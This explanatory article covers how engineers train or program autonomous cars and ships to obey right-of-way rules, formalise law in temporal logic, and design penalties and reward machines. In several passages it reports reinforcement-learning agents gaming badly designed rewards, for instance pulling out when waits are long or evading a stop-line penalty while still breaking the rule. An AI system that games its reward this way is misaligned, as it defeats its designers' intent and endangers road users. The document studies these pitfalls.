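# Training autonomous agents to follow right-of-way rules and other legal norms

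## Right-of-way rules and how agents are trained

A right-of-way rule is a legal norm (a rule of law that obliges, forbids or permits conduct under stated conditions) that determines which of two parties on conflicting paths must let the other go first. In a common case, two cars reach a crossing without signs or traffic lights at the same moment, one from the south and one from the east, in a country where traffic keeps to the right. The *Convention on Road Traffic*, a United Nations treaty signed in Vienna in 1968, requires each driver to give way to vehicles approaching from the right. The car from the south has the other car on its right, so it must wait.

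People learn right-of-way rules from a handbook and an instructor. An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its actions without a person approving each one. Engineers can write the rules into its program, or they can train it by letting it practise, usually in simulation, and rating its actions so that giving way when required earns a higher score than pushing through. The same choice arises for ships and for other legal norms, from speed limits to the privacy rules that apply to software agents built on language models.

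### What the rule does for each party

Under the *Convention on Road Traffic*, a driver who has to give way must not continue if doing so might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. This does not always require stopping, so the driver may legally cross first if the other car is still far off.

The rule also lets the other driver expect the first to yield, so she can drive on without working out what he intends. She cannot rely on this blindly, because the treaty requires every driver nearing an intersection to take extra care. The rule saves time and prevents collisions only if both drivers know it. The U.S. Army's *Stay safe driving*, a refresher for its personnel in Germany, quotes a specialist at a driver testing station who says the biggest weakness testers see is ignorance of priority to the right at unmarked intersections. A driver who does not know the rule fails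 to wait when he should and hesitates when everyone else expects him to go.

The treaty also lets countries where traffic keeps to the left set their own right-of-way rules for intersections, so a car that has learned to yield to the right has learned a rule that is not the law everywhere.

### Three encounters at sea

The rules at sea are the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions, which date from 1972 and took effect in 1977. *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, a handbook from the American ocean agency NOAA, contains their text. When two ships are in sight of each other and at risk of collision, three kinds of encounter matter most.

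When two power-driven vessels are crossing, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side is the give-way vessel. It must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, must not cross ahead of the other. The vessel on the right again has priority. It is called the stand-on vessel and must hold its course and speed.

When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, neither has priority. Both turn to starboard and pass port side to port side.

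An overtaking vessel must keep clear of the vessel it is overtaking. A vessel is overtaking if it comes up from more than 22.5 degrees aft of a line drawn straight out from the other ship's side. Its duty lasts until it is finally past and clear, even if the angle between the ships changes. If a fast ship is overtaking a slow one on the slow ship's starboard side, anyone who saw only that moment might take it for a crossing and tell the slow ship to yield. Under the COLREGs, the fast ship must still keep clear. Two ships in identical positions can therefore have different duties depending on how they got there, and a machine that judges each instant separately will get this wrong.

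The duty to hold course has no real counterpart at road crossings. The closest rule in the road treaty bans braking abruptly without a safety reason. Ships need a stricter rule because they respond slowly. If the give-way vessel turns to pass behind the other, and the other slows down to be polite, the two manoeuvres can cancel out. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973), describing the then-new rules, called the stand-on vessel "privileged" and the give-way vessel "burdened", but the stand-on vessel also has duties, which change as the danger grows. At first it must keep its course and speed. Once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, the stand-on vessel may manoeuvre. It must manoeuvre when the ships are so close that the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent a collision.

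The rules also cover how a ship yields. NOAA's text requires the give-way vessel to take "early and substantial action", and any change of course or speed should be large enough for another ship to notice by eye or on radar. Ships should avoid making a series of small changes. A ship can therefore keep a safe distance from every other ship and still fall short of the legal standard for manoeuvring.

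### Reinforcement learning, with numbers

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward over time. At each time step, the car from the south, for example, receives a state that describes its own speed, its distance to the crossing, and the position and speed of the other car. It then takes an action, such as braking, holding its speed or accelerating, and receives a new state and a reward, which is a single number. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) defines the policy as a function that assigns a probability to every action in each state. Training changes the policy but leaves the reward as the engineers wrote it.

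The agent should not simply grab the largest reward available now, so training maximises the return, the sum of all rewards to come. Later rewards count for less. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so a return over three steps is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, each step of waiting gives a reward of −1, and clearing the crossing gives +10. A car that brakes, waits and then crosses receives −1, −1 and +10, so its return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. A car that pulls out in front of a car coming from the right receives 0, +10 and 0, so its return is 0 + 9 + 0 = 9. Because the second return is higher, training on these rewards produces a car that ignores priority to the right.

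With a penalty of 5 for failing to give way, pulling out is worth −5 + 9 = 4. Waiting is worth 6.2, so the trained car will wait. Any penalty above 2.8 would be enough when the wait is short. But if the car has to wait four steps before it can cross, waiting is worth only about 3.1, while pulling out is still worth 4. A car trained with this penalty would therefore learn to yield on a quiet road but to pull out on a busy one, where waits are longer.

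Real reward functions fail this way too. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a case from W. Bradley Knox and colleagues in which an object blocks the road. The agent may prefer to crash into it because the penalties for standing still add up to more than the penalty for a collision.

The discount factor needs care for the same reason. At 0.9, a collision sixty steps away counts for less than 0.2 per cent of its penalty, compared with about 55 per cent at 0.99. For a ship that must act minutes ahead, this choice can determine whether "early" action increases the agent's discounted return at all.

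One classic method, q-learning, keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the return that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. After every step, it moves this estimate towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Over many repetitions, the reward for clearing the crossing and any penalties on the way come to affect the estimates for earlier actions, such as braking thirty metres before the crossing. When there are too many states to store the estimates in a table, a neural network computes them instead. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy in the limit, but Xu and colleagues note that this requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. No real training run does that, and the agent gets the least practice in the rarest situations.

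Rewards that arrive late make things harder. Xu and colleagues describe a simulated car that must cross a residential area, stopping for exactly one time unit at each intersection on ordinary roads and never stopping on priority roads. It gets 1 at the end if it arrived having kept these rules, and 0 otherwise. Two existing learning methods were still averaging close to zero after as many as two million training steps, while the method that Xu and colleagues propose, which also infers the stages through which the reward depends on past behaviour, found the best policy within 100,000. A single verdict at the end of a trip gives the learner very little to work with. (The rule in this example is also cruder than the legal one, since the car has to stop even when nobody is coming.)

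### Imitation learning

An agent can also learn by copying people, which is called imitation learning. Engineers record people driving or steering, then adjust the policy until it produces the same action as the person in each recorded situation, so nobody has to write a reward. The agent can pick up right-of-way rules this way because most of the people recorded know them, but it can also pick up their bad habits. The recordings also contain few of the situations that good drivers avoid, and an agent that drifts slightly off course can soon reach a situation for which it has no example. A related approach, inverse reinforcement learning, uses the recordings to estimate the reward that the driver seems to have been pursuing, and then trains the agent on that reward. Abouelazm and colleagues note that this approach needs a lot of computation and varied data.

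### Where a legal rule can enter

Engineers can bring priority to the right into the car's behaviour in at least five places:

- In the demonstrations. They select recordings in which drivers gave way, or discard those in which drivers did not, and the policy copies what remains.
- In the reward. A program checks whether the car gave way and adds or subtracts a number, like the penalty of 5 above.
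- In a constraint. The rule stays out of the reward, and training looks for the highest return among policies that keep violations under a limit, say one failure to give way in ten thousand crossings.
- In an action mask. Before the policy picks an action, a separate program removes the ones that would break the rule. While the other car is close, "accelerate" is not on the menu.
- In a planner's cost function. A planner is a program that compares possible paths and takes the cheapest. Engineers add a cost to every path that cuts in front of the car from the right. This needs no learning.

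Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, list other methods from ship navigation, such as fixed distance and angle thresholds, and virtual obstacles that make the planner steer around empty water. They argue that these indirect methods, including cost functions, usually fail to capture how a duty unfolds over time and often leave unclear which interpretation of the COLREGs the engineer chose.

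Demonstrations, rewards, constraints and masks differ in how firmly they bind the agent. Demonstrations and rewards only make compliance more likely. Krasowski and Althoff point out that a reward cannot guarantee compliance because training only maximises the reward. The car that pulls out at once breaks the rule but gets a higher return, because it avoids the four steps of waiting that yielding would require. A constraint sets a limit, but the agent may still break the rule many times while it is learning. A mask blocks the forbidden action from the start of training, provided that its program encodes the rule and identifies the situation correctly.

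Research on autonomous cars has paid surprisingly little attention to right of way. A review by Abouelazm and colleagues sorted published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The traffic-rule terms mostly covered simple matters such as staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit, and the review cites only one work on right of way. Checking a speed limit takes one measurement, but to apply priority to the right, the agent must identify the other car, predict its path and judge whether its driver would have to brake hard.

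### Training a rule in or programming it

Deciding who must yield is often easy to program, but carrying it out is harder because the law doesn't specify when to brake, how far to turn or how large a gap is enough. The answers depend on speed, weather and what the other party does next. Engineers who program this part usually use a planner that searches for a good path or solves an optimisation problem. Rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, often give such planners constraints that are hard to solve, according to Krasowski and Althoff, and some planners must solve the problem repeatedly as the ship moves. With a trained policy, most of that computation happens beforehand, during training. In "end-to-end" systems, one network turns sensor data directly into driving. These systems have no separate planning stage where an engineer could insert the rule, so engineers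 must add it through training or a check on the output.

Programming a right-of-way rule is better than training it in almost every way a lawyer would care about. An engineer can point to the line of code that makes the car yield to the right, and can replace it when the car moves to a country with a different rule. The line also works from the first day. A trained policy needs new training and new tests when the law changes, and nobody can find the rule by reading the network. Engineers who program the rule still have to balance it against progress and comfort, and Abouelazm and colleagues say that the weaknesses they found in reward functions extend to the objectives engineers write for conventional planners.

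There is a strong case for training agents in how to yield, but a weak one for training them to decide who must yield. The two tasks can be handled separately. In Krasowski and Althoff's system, a program works out which actions comply with the COLREGs, and a trained policy chooses among them.

However an agent is given the rule, evaluators need to find out three things about it. The first is how often it gives way when it has a duty to. The second is whether people can predict what it will do. A ship that yields by ten tiny turns may score perfectly on distance while the officer on the other ship can't tell what it is doing. The third is how the agent behaves in situations the rule did not foresee. The COLREGs allow for such situations. Under NOAA's text, special circumstances may make a departure from the rules necessary "to avoid immediate danger". An experienced captain has some sense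 of when to depart from the rules, but a trained agent has only what its training data, reward and programmed checks have given it.

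## From the text of a rule to a test a machine can run

Before engineers can reward a car for giving way, or block its accelerator when it should wait, they need a rule checker, a program that determines whether the car had to give way and whether it did. The legal text is too imprecise to serve as one. The road treaty gives no figure for "abrupt" braking, and the COLREGs require action "in ample time" without specifying a number of minutes.

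Formalisation turns the text of a rule into a formula that a program can evaluate. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues did this for German motorways in four steps. They collected the legal sources on each rule, restated the rule in exact everyday language, defined the tests that the restatement relies on, and combined those tests into a formula. The restatement lets lawyers make corrections without knowing formal logic. The team then ran the formulas on recorded traffic.

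### Choosing the law

Rizaldi and Althoff, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, started from the 1968 road treaty because many countries have ratified it, so one set of formulas could serve in many places. The treaty is less concrete than national traffic law, so Maierhofer and colleagues combined it with the German Road Traffic Regulation, court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers. Courts settle much that a statute leaves open. For priority to the right, for example, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff cite one section of the Regulation and four court decisions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*.

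The same manoeuvre can pass a test based on one jurisdiction's rules and fail a test based on another's. Karimi and Duggirala's *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections* formalises part of the California driver handbook. At a junction without signs, the handbook gives priority to the vehicle that arrives first, and to the vehicle on the right only when two arrive at the same time. The German rule does not take order of arrival into account. If the car from the south reaches the junction two seconds before the car on its right, it may go first in California, but in Germany it has to wait unless it can cross without endangering the other car.

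Sources also differ in legal force. The UK Highway Code mixes obligations, which may carry a penalty, with advice that usually contains the word "should". *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner) points out that most of the Code is not binding by itself, although courts may use it to decide who was liable. A checker that treats every sentence of the Code as an obligation would report violations where no law was broken.

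### Predicates

Most traffic rules have a condition and a duty. For priority to the right, the condition is that another car is coming from the right and the paths cross, and the duty is not to enter the junction if that would endanger the other car. One paragraph of law can also contain several rules. Section 4(1) of the German Regulation covers both the distance a driver must keep and when a driver may brake, so each needs its own formula.

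Engineers then express the condition and the duty using predicates, which are true-or-false tests of the situation. Each predicate must be defined in terms of things a machine can measure, such as position, heading or speed, and this can be difficult. To formalise the rule that drivers keep to the rightmost lane except when overtaking, Rizaldi and Althoff had to define overtaking. In their definition, it begins when a corner of the car touches the lane divider while another vehicle is ahead, and ends when the car is completely back in its original lane with that vehicle behind it. The definition works only once the manoeuvre is over. That suits a court examining a car's black box, the use Rizaldi and Althoff had in mind, but is awkward for a learner that needs a reward at every step.

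Maierhofer and colleagues give each approach to a German junction a priority number based on its signs. For a car going straight on, the number is 5 on a priority road, 3 on an approach without signs, 2 at a yield sign and 1 at a stop sign. The car with the higher number goes first. If the numbers are equal and no traffic light is working, the car coming from the right goes first.

The test also has to define "endanger" in numbers. The car that has to yield fails if it is in the area where the paths cross and the other car will arrive there within 1 second. It also fails if it enters that area while the other car is there or less than half a second ahead of it, or if it makes the other car brake at 1 m/s² or more from within 15 metres. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres in a second, so the yielding car can cut in closely and still pass. The test also misses cases where the other driver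 is forced to brake hard 30 metres away but has eased off by the time 15 metres remain, even though the treaty forbids making a driver slow abruptly.

### Always, eventually, until

Ordinary logic can combine predicates with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Traffic rules also depend on order and duration, which temporal logic adds through a few operators:

- **G φ** ("always"): φ is true at every time step from now on.
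- **F φ** ("eventually"): φ is true at one or more time steps from now on.
- **φ U ψ** ("until"): φ stays true at every step until ψ becomes true.

A subscript limits an operator to a period of time. F with the subscript [0, 130] means "at some point in the next 130 seconds", and G with the same subscript means "throughout the next 130 seconds". Temporal logic with these limits is called metric temporal logic. The older linear temporal logic has the operators without the limits, so it can express that a ship must turn eventually, but not by when.

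Some rules depend on what a driver did earlier. In Germany, a driver must stop before passing a stop sign, so Maierhofer and colleagues use an operator that means "at least once in the past". Their formula requires the car to have stood still for 3 seconds at some earlier point, less than 1 metre from the line.

A typical rule has the form G(condition ⟹ duty), which means that at every moment, if the condition holds, then the duty must be met. Logicians count an "if … then" statement as true whenever its "if" part is false, so a car that never meets another car at a junction scores perfect compliance with priority to the right. This convention causes no problems in proofs, but it makes compliance statistics misleading.

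### The crossing rule at sea

Krasowski and Althoff write the duty of the give-way vessel in a crossing as follows, with their predicate names put into words and their numbers filled in:

G( persistent crossing ⟹ ( F₍₀,₁₃₀₎ *turned at least 20° to starboard* ∧ F₍₆₀,₂₀₀₎ *no collision course* ) )

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the subscripts are time intervals in seconds, including the end points. They are calculated from two parameters, a reaction time of 60 seconds and a manoeuvre time of 70 seconds. The turn must happen within 60 + 70 = 130 seconds. The ships must be off a collision course at some moment between 60 seconds and 60 + 2 × 70 = 200 seconds.

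A crossing exists when the other ship is to the right of the ship under test, is heading towards the left, and is on a collision course with it. Two ships are on a collision course only if they are closing fast enough to cover the distance between them within 420 seconds. Ships travelling at 5 m/s at right angles to each other close at about 7.1 m/s, so the test can first detect a crossing when they are about 3 kilometres apart.

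The word "persistent" excludes encounters that would resolve themselves. The checker predicts both ships' movements, assuming they hold course and speed. The rule applies from the last time step before the crossing begins, if the predicted crossing then lasts until the 60 seconds are up. Krasowski and Althoff describe these 60 seconds as the time an officer would need to decide whether the encounter will last, which is longer than it takes to react.

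If a ship turns 25 degrees to starboard after 100 seconds and is off the collision course after 150, it has followed the rule. If it makes the same turn after 140 seconds, it has broken the rule, even if it then passes a kilometre behind the other ship.

Very few of these numbers come from the treaty:

| What the COLREGs require or presuppose | What the formula tests | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
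| The other ship is on the starboard side | It lies between 5° and 112.5° to the right of the bow | 112.5° follows from the treaty's definition of overtaking; the engineers chose 5° |
| There is a risk of collision | The ships would pass too close (within three ship lengths) and are closing fast enough to meet within 420 seconds | Engineers' choice |
| The give-way vessel acts in ample time | It turns within 130 seconds and is off the collision course at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds | Engineers' choice |
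| Other ships can easily notice the change of course | The turn is at least 20° | Engineers' choice |

The formula also departs from the treaty in ways that no change of number would repair. Under the COLREGs, a give-way vessel may slow down and let the other ship pass ahead. The formula counts only a turn, so a ship that yields by slowing down breaks it. In the other direction, the turning test adds up all changes of heading since the encounter began. Five turns of 5 degrees therefore pass, although the COLREGs tell ships to avoid a series of small changes. (When Krasowski and Althoff select actions for their trained ship, they close this gap by requiring the full 20 degrees within 40 seconds.)

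The formula for the stand-on vessel uses "until" to forbid turns of 10 degrees or more while the vessel remains the stand-on vessel. It checks only the course and omits the duty to hold speed.

### One threshold, two verdicts

Krasowski and Althoff changed one of these numbers between two versions of their work. In 2021, they defined a ship as being on a collision course if its relative motion would carry it into a circle around the other ship with a radius of one ship length. In 2024, they increased the radius to three ship lengths to include ships that would pass each other at an unsafe distance.

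In a hypothetical encounter, two ships, each 175 metres long, are travelling at 5 m/s. The first is heading north, and the second is approaching from its right, heading west. If both hold course and speed, the first will cross 566 metres ahead of the second, and they will come no closer than 400 metres. The first ship does hold its course and speed.

With the 2021 radius of 175 metres, the ships were never on a collision course, so the crossing rule didn't apply and the first ship complied. With the 2024 radius of 525 metres, they were on a collision course, and the first ship broke the rule by holding its course instead of turning at least 20 degrees. The tracks, speeds and treaty are the same in both cases. An agent trained against the 2021 checker would learn to pass at 400 metres, while one trained against the 2024 checker would learn to turn away.

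### German formulas and Californian rules

Karimi and Duggirala used a different kind of logic, answer set programming. The programmer writes facts and if-then rules, and a solver works out what follows from them. Their version of priority to the right is close to the handbook's sentence: vehicle 1 must yield to vehicle 2 if both are at the intersection, they arrived at the same time, and vehicle 2 is to the right of vehicle 1. The rules for junctions without signs take about 150 lines.

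This format shows who must yield to whom and why. It labels each duty to yield with the rule that created it, so an engineer can see whether a car stopped because the other car had arrived first or because the other car was on the right. A formula in metric temporal logic gives only true or false for the whole rule. The German formula for priority to the right is also much harder to read because it lists combinations of turning directions one by one. Maierhofer and colleagues left some of these combinations out of the printed version to save space.

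The Californian rules are less precise about how to yield, and the handbook uses the word in several senses. At a yield sign, it means slowing down and being ready to stop. On a steep road too narrow for two vehicles to pass, the vehicle facing downhill yields by backing up. The handbook doesn't define yielding at junctions without signs, so Karimi and Duggirala defined it as stopping and waiting. Their model leaves out how hard the other driver has to brake, whereas the German formulas include distances, decelerations and waiting times. The Californian model also depends on drivers using their turn signals correctly.

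To apply the right-of-way rule, a program needs thresholds for "on the right" and "at the same time." Karimi and Duggirala define "on the right" as an angle of between 30 and 150 degrees. They set the lower limit at 30 because, although federal guidance recommends that roads meet at no less than 75 degrees, they found a junction in Sacramento where two meet at 40. Whether two cars arrive "at the same time" depends on how finely the program divides time. If one car arrives at 10.2 seconds and another at 10.7, a program with one-second steps treats them as simultaneous, and the car on the right goes first. With half-second steps, the earlier car goes first, whichever side it is on.

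Each project leaves out many real traffic situations. The German junction rules assume a clear view and exclude pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers. Karimi and Duggirala wrote their formulas only for vehicles, although the handbook's rules also cover pedestrians, so neither set is ready for a town centre. Krasowski and Althoff restrict their ship checker to two power-driven vessels on the open sea.

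### What happened with human drivers

Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 recorded trajectories against their motorway rules. Each trajectory was several seconds long, and most came from a drone survey of German motorways. Only 36.56 per cent of the vehicles obeyed all the rules tested. Nearly 95 per cent never braked unnecessarily, 77.92 per cent kept to the speed limit, and 62.92 per cent kept a safe distance throughout.

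The result for distance is worse than it looks, because the checker was lenient. The required distance combines the braking distances of both cars with the distance covered during a reaction time, which Maierhofer and colleagues set at 0.3 seconds. At 120 km/h, behind a car at the same speed, the required distance is less than 13 metres. A reaction time of one second, closer to what a person needs, would raise it to 36 metres, and even more drivers would have failed.

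The perfect scores are less informative. Every vehicle complied with the rule on leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles, but that rule applies only in congested or slow-moving traffic, and the recordings contained none.

Maierhofer and colleagues found the same problem at two junctions with signs. About 90 per cent of vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule, but most vehicles never passed a stop sign, so the rate among those that did must have been much lower. Many of these rolled slowly over the line, and some stopped on it or just beyond it. They give no figure for priority to the right. Karimi and Duggirala tested their rules only in CARLA, a driving simulator, and judged the traffic by watching it.

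When most drivers fail a test, either they are breaking the law or the test is stricter than the law. The stop-sign figures probably include both kinds of failure. Rolling over the line is a violation on any reading of the law, but a driver who stops completely for two seconds also fails, because the test applies a 3-second minimum that Maierhofer and colleagues list among their "user-defined parameters". Recordings alone are not enough to tell the two apart, so someone has to review the failed cases and judge how a court would have ruled.

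An engineer who used the motorway checker to filter recordings for imitation learning would have to discard nearly two thirds of them.

### Vague terms

Maierhofer and colleagues attribute the vagueness of traffic law to limited evidence. Courts have to judge cases in which nobody knows the exact speeds and distances, so a precise limit would often be useless. An autonomous car records these quantities, so its makers can use precise limits.

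Vague terms let one rule cover circumstances its drafters could not list. The COLREGs require every ship to proceed at a "safe speed", which depends on visibility, traffic, the state of the sea and how quickly the ship can stop. Krasowski and Althoff replace the term with a fixed maximum, 9.5 m/s (about 18 knots) in their experiments. Their simulated ship cannot go faster than that, so it always satisfies the rule, and they leave the rule out of the set they enforce. A real ship moving at 9.5 m/s in thick fog would also pass this test, although few maritime courts would consider that speed safe.

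A formula can cover varying weather better than a separate speed limit for each condition. For German motorways, Maierhofer and colleagues require a car to drive slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road it can see, so the permitted speed falls as fog thickens. It is harder to formalize the German rule that lets a driver pass slow traffic on the right at a "slightly higher speed". Maierhofer and colleagues cap the difference in speed at 5.55 m/s, or 20 km/h, and count traffic as congested when at least three vehicles ahead in the lane are moving at 10 km/h or less. Another team could reasonably have chosen 15 km/h or five vehicles.

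A lawyer can object that whoever picks such a number is making law rather than interpreting it. Legislators left the term open so that courts could decide case by case, and an engineer has now decided every case in advance, without a mandate or a hearing. Krasowski and Althoff provide some evidence for this objection when they explain that they have to tune the parameters by hand so that a ship can satisfy all the rules. For example, the ship must detect an encounter early enough to finish its turn before the situation becomes an emergency. The numbers therefore reflect what the machine can do as well as what the treaty means.

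The usual reply is that people can inspect an explicit threshold. A harbour authority that thinks 20 degrees is too small a turn can object to it. A policy trained only on recordings also has limits on how late it brakes and how closely it passes, but nobody can look them up.

This reply is right about transparency, but transparency doesn't give the engineer authority to set the number. Publishing a number lets other people contest it, but they need somewhere to do so. The German teams at least consulted lawyers and tied their rules to court decisions. Where no court has ruled, it is better for a regulator to set the figure, or for engineers to report results for a range of values so readers can see which verdicts depend on the choice.

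### Translating the law automatically

Formalising a traffic code by hand takes experts a long time, which makes automatic translation attractive. Karimi and Duggirala mention two earlier tools, ARSENAL and VARED, that extract formulas from ordinary English. Both produce only linear temporal logic, so neither could express the 130-second deadline in the crossing rule.

Sartor and Wyner (December 2025) avoid the problem by restricting the language. People write the rules in Logical English, which uses fixed sentence patterns, so a lawyer can read them, and software converts them into the programming language Prolog. Somebody still has to rewrite the Highway Code in those patterns, and if they misread a rule, the program will contain the same error.

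A large language model can draft a formula from the statute in seconds, but the formula may be valid logic and still misstate the law. Replacing "always" with "eventually" in the stand-on rule, for example, would let a ship turn freely as long as it held its course for a moment. Human experts make mistakes too. In Krasowski and Althoff's definition of when an emergency is over, the sentence requires the distance between the ships to be larger than a set minimum, but the formula below it requires the distance to be no larger than that minimum.

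*Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from a Chinese project that also uses metric temporal logic, combines two ways to catch such errors. Equivalence verification checks whether two versions of a rule agree in every possible case. Model checking searches all the states of a simplified model for one in which a required property fails. Rizaldi and Althoff use a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, to make sure that the checking program agrees with the formula. All these methods compare one formal object with another. If a person or language model drafts a formula that misstates the statute, and the comparison version contains the same mistake, every check will succeed.

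Measuring the error rate of a translated rule requires cases that lawyers have judged. Karimi and Duggirala propose counting false positives, where the program reports a duty to stop that the handbook was not meant to impose, and false negatives, where it misses an intended one. They name legislators, attorneys, police and transport engineers as the authorities on what the handbook means. They have not yet done this count.

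A useful test set consists of encounters in which the rule applies or nearly applies, many of them close to the thresholds. If only one recording in a hundred contains a crossing, a formula that gets every crossing wrong will still agree with the correct one 99 per cent of the time, because both are automatically true when there is no crossing.

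## From the test to a reward or penalty

A rule checker determines whether a stretch of driving or sailing broke a rule, but training requires a number at every time step. Engineers therefore have to decide how large the penalty for a violation should be, when to apply it, and whether a near miss should get a smaller penalty than a gross violation.

### Three kinds of penalty

Suppose a car must always stay at least 20 metres behind the car ahead. (The legal distance depends on speed, but a fixed one keeps the arithmetic simple.) A checker measures the gap once a second. Car A's gaps are 32, 26, 21, 17, 18 and 24 metres, and car B's are 32, 26, 21, 19, 19 and 19. Both cars break the rule, but car A gets closer and car B stays too close for longer.

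A fixed penalty charges an amount P once per violation:

penalty = P × (number of violations)

If P is 10, each car loses 10. This teaches the agent to avoid violations altogether. But once the gap falls below 20 metres, the agent faces no further loss, so the penalty gives it no reason to open the gap again.

A penalty per time step charges an amount c for as long as the violation lasts:

penalty = c × (number of time steps in violation)

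If c is 5, car A loses 10 and car B loses 15. The agent learns to end violations quickly, which usually serves the law's purpose, but not always. For example, a car that has wrongly entered a junction can reduce its penalty by accelerating through it.

A graded penalty charges for the size of the violation, here k points for every metre missing at every step:

penalty = k × (sum of max(0, 20 − gap) over all time steps)

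If k is 1, car A loses 3 + 2 = 5 and car B loses 3. The agent gets useful feedback even when it fails, because smaller violations get smaller penalties. But a very small violation gets almost no penalty, so an agent that is also rewarded for saving time may settle at 19.5 metres.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) combines all three. Its simulated car drives along a city road with two sets of traffic lights and a pedestrian crossing. The penalty for a collision is 50. The penalty for speeding is 10 per one-second step, whether the car is 1 km/h or 50 km/h over the limit, so five seconds of speeding carry the same penalty as a crash (before discounting). The graded term applies when the car would hit the one ahead in less than 2 seconds at current speeds. It equals 2 × log(t/2), where t is that time in seconds, so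 it is −1.4 at 1 second and −4.6 at 0.2 seconds. The logarithm has no lower limit, but it falls slowly. Even at 0.02 seconds the penalty is only 9.2, less than the 10 for running a red light.

The point at which a penalty begins matters as much as its size. In an earlier version, Braoui and colleagues penalised the car for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light or an occupied pedestrian crossing. The car stopped too early, and when they shortened the distance, it learned to avoid the penalty while still breaking the rule. They solved this by placing an imaginary car of zero length at the stop line whenever the light turned yellow or red or a pedestrian appeared. The real car could then treat stopping as following another vehicle, for which it already had a graded signal. The car had no collisions in 25 test runs for each driving style. However, the results cover only speeds,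 gaps and collisions, not red lights run, so they are weak evidence about the traffic-rule terms.

### Robustness as a reward

Robustness puts a single number on how far a trajectory satisfies or violates a temporal-logic formula. It belongs to signal temporal logic, which applies the same timed operators to measured quantities like gaps and speeds. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, give the standard way to calculate it:

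- For a comparison such as "gap ≥ 20", the robustness is gap − 20.
- For "and", it is the smaller of the two values. For "or", it is the larger.
- For "always", it is the smallest value over the period. For "eventually", it is the largest.

At the six time steps, car A's values are 12, 6, 1, −3, −2 and 4. The rule contains "always", so the robustness of the whole trajectory is the smallest of these, −3. Car B's values are 12, 6, 1, −1, −1 and −1, so its robustness is −1. A car whose smallest gap was 21 metres would score +1.

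| Training signal | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, 10 per violation | −10 | −10 |
| Penalty per time step, 5 per second | −10 | −15 |
| Graded penalty, 1 per metre per second | −5 | −3 |
| Robustness of the whole trajectory | −3 | −1 |

Car A scores better under the penalty per time step, and car B under the graded penalty and robustness. The law does not rank the two cars, so the engineer has to decide which is better.

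Unlike the three penalties, robustness also rewards compliance, even far beyond what the law requires. If the agent's reward at each time step is the robustness value, a car 100 metres behind the one ahead receives 80 points a second, and the agent learns to stay far back. Engineers can prevent this by capping the value at zero, which turns it back into a graded penalty.

Rules with a condition cause a subtler problem. In logic, "if a car is coming from the right, wait" means "no car is coming from the right, or wait", and the robustness of an "or" statement is the larger of the values of its two parts. When the nearest car is very far away, the robustness is therefore high whatever the agent does. An agent trained with a reward based on this formula can earn a high reward by avoiding junctions with traffic.

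Average robustness can also mislead. Suppose one policy always satisfies a rule with a robustness of 1, while another scores 10 in 40 per cent of trips and −3 in the rest. The second policy breaks the rule on most trips, yet its average is higher, at 2.2. For this reason Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, maximise the probability of satisfying the formula and use average robustness only as an extra performance measure.

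### Rules that depend on the past

A car rolling at walking pace one metre beyond a stop line has broken the law unless it stopped before the line. Its position and speed are the same whether or not it stopped, so a reward calculated from them alone cannot be right in both cases.

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state (the Markov property). Rules about sequences violate this assumption. The usual remedy, also used in *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola et al., 2026), is to add a small automaton that tracks the relevant history. The learner then sees both the car's physical state and the automaton's state, and the reward depends only on that pair.

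An automaton that also outputs rewards is called a reward machine. The one that Xu and colleagues give for their residential area, where the car stops for one time unit at junctions on ordinary roads but not on priority roads, has four states:

- **Priority road.** If the car stops at a junction, the machine moves to Violation. If the car drives on, the machine stays here or moves to Ordinary road, depending on which kind of road the car is now on.
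- **Ordinary road.** If the car stops at a junction, the machine moves to Stopped. If the car drives through, it moves to Violation.
- **Stopped.** If the car remains stopped for another time unit, the machine moves to Violation. If the car turns, it joins a priority road, and the machine moves to Priority road. If the car goes straight on, the machine moves back to Ordinary road.
- **Violation.** The machine never leaves this state, and the car can earn nothing more.

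The car receives a reward of 1 if it reaches its destination while the machine is in the Priority road state, because the destination is on a priority road. Every other transition gives 0.

A known reward machine also lets the agent learn more from each step, because q-learning keeps a separate set of estimates for each machine state and updates all of them after every action. When a car on an ordinary road drives through a junction without stopping, the agent learns that this was a violation. The same step also updates the estimates for a car on a priority road, for which driving through would have been correct.

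Xu and colleagues' method infers the machine from trips whose rewards contradict the current hypothesis. Finding the smallest machine that fits a set of trips is computationally hard (the decision problem is NP-complete). For a legal rule, engineers can usually write the machine by hand because they already know what the car must do. For overtaking at sea, one state could record that the ship began as the overtaking vessel, and the machine would stay in that state until the ship was past and clear.

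### Adding clocks

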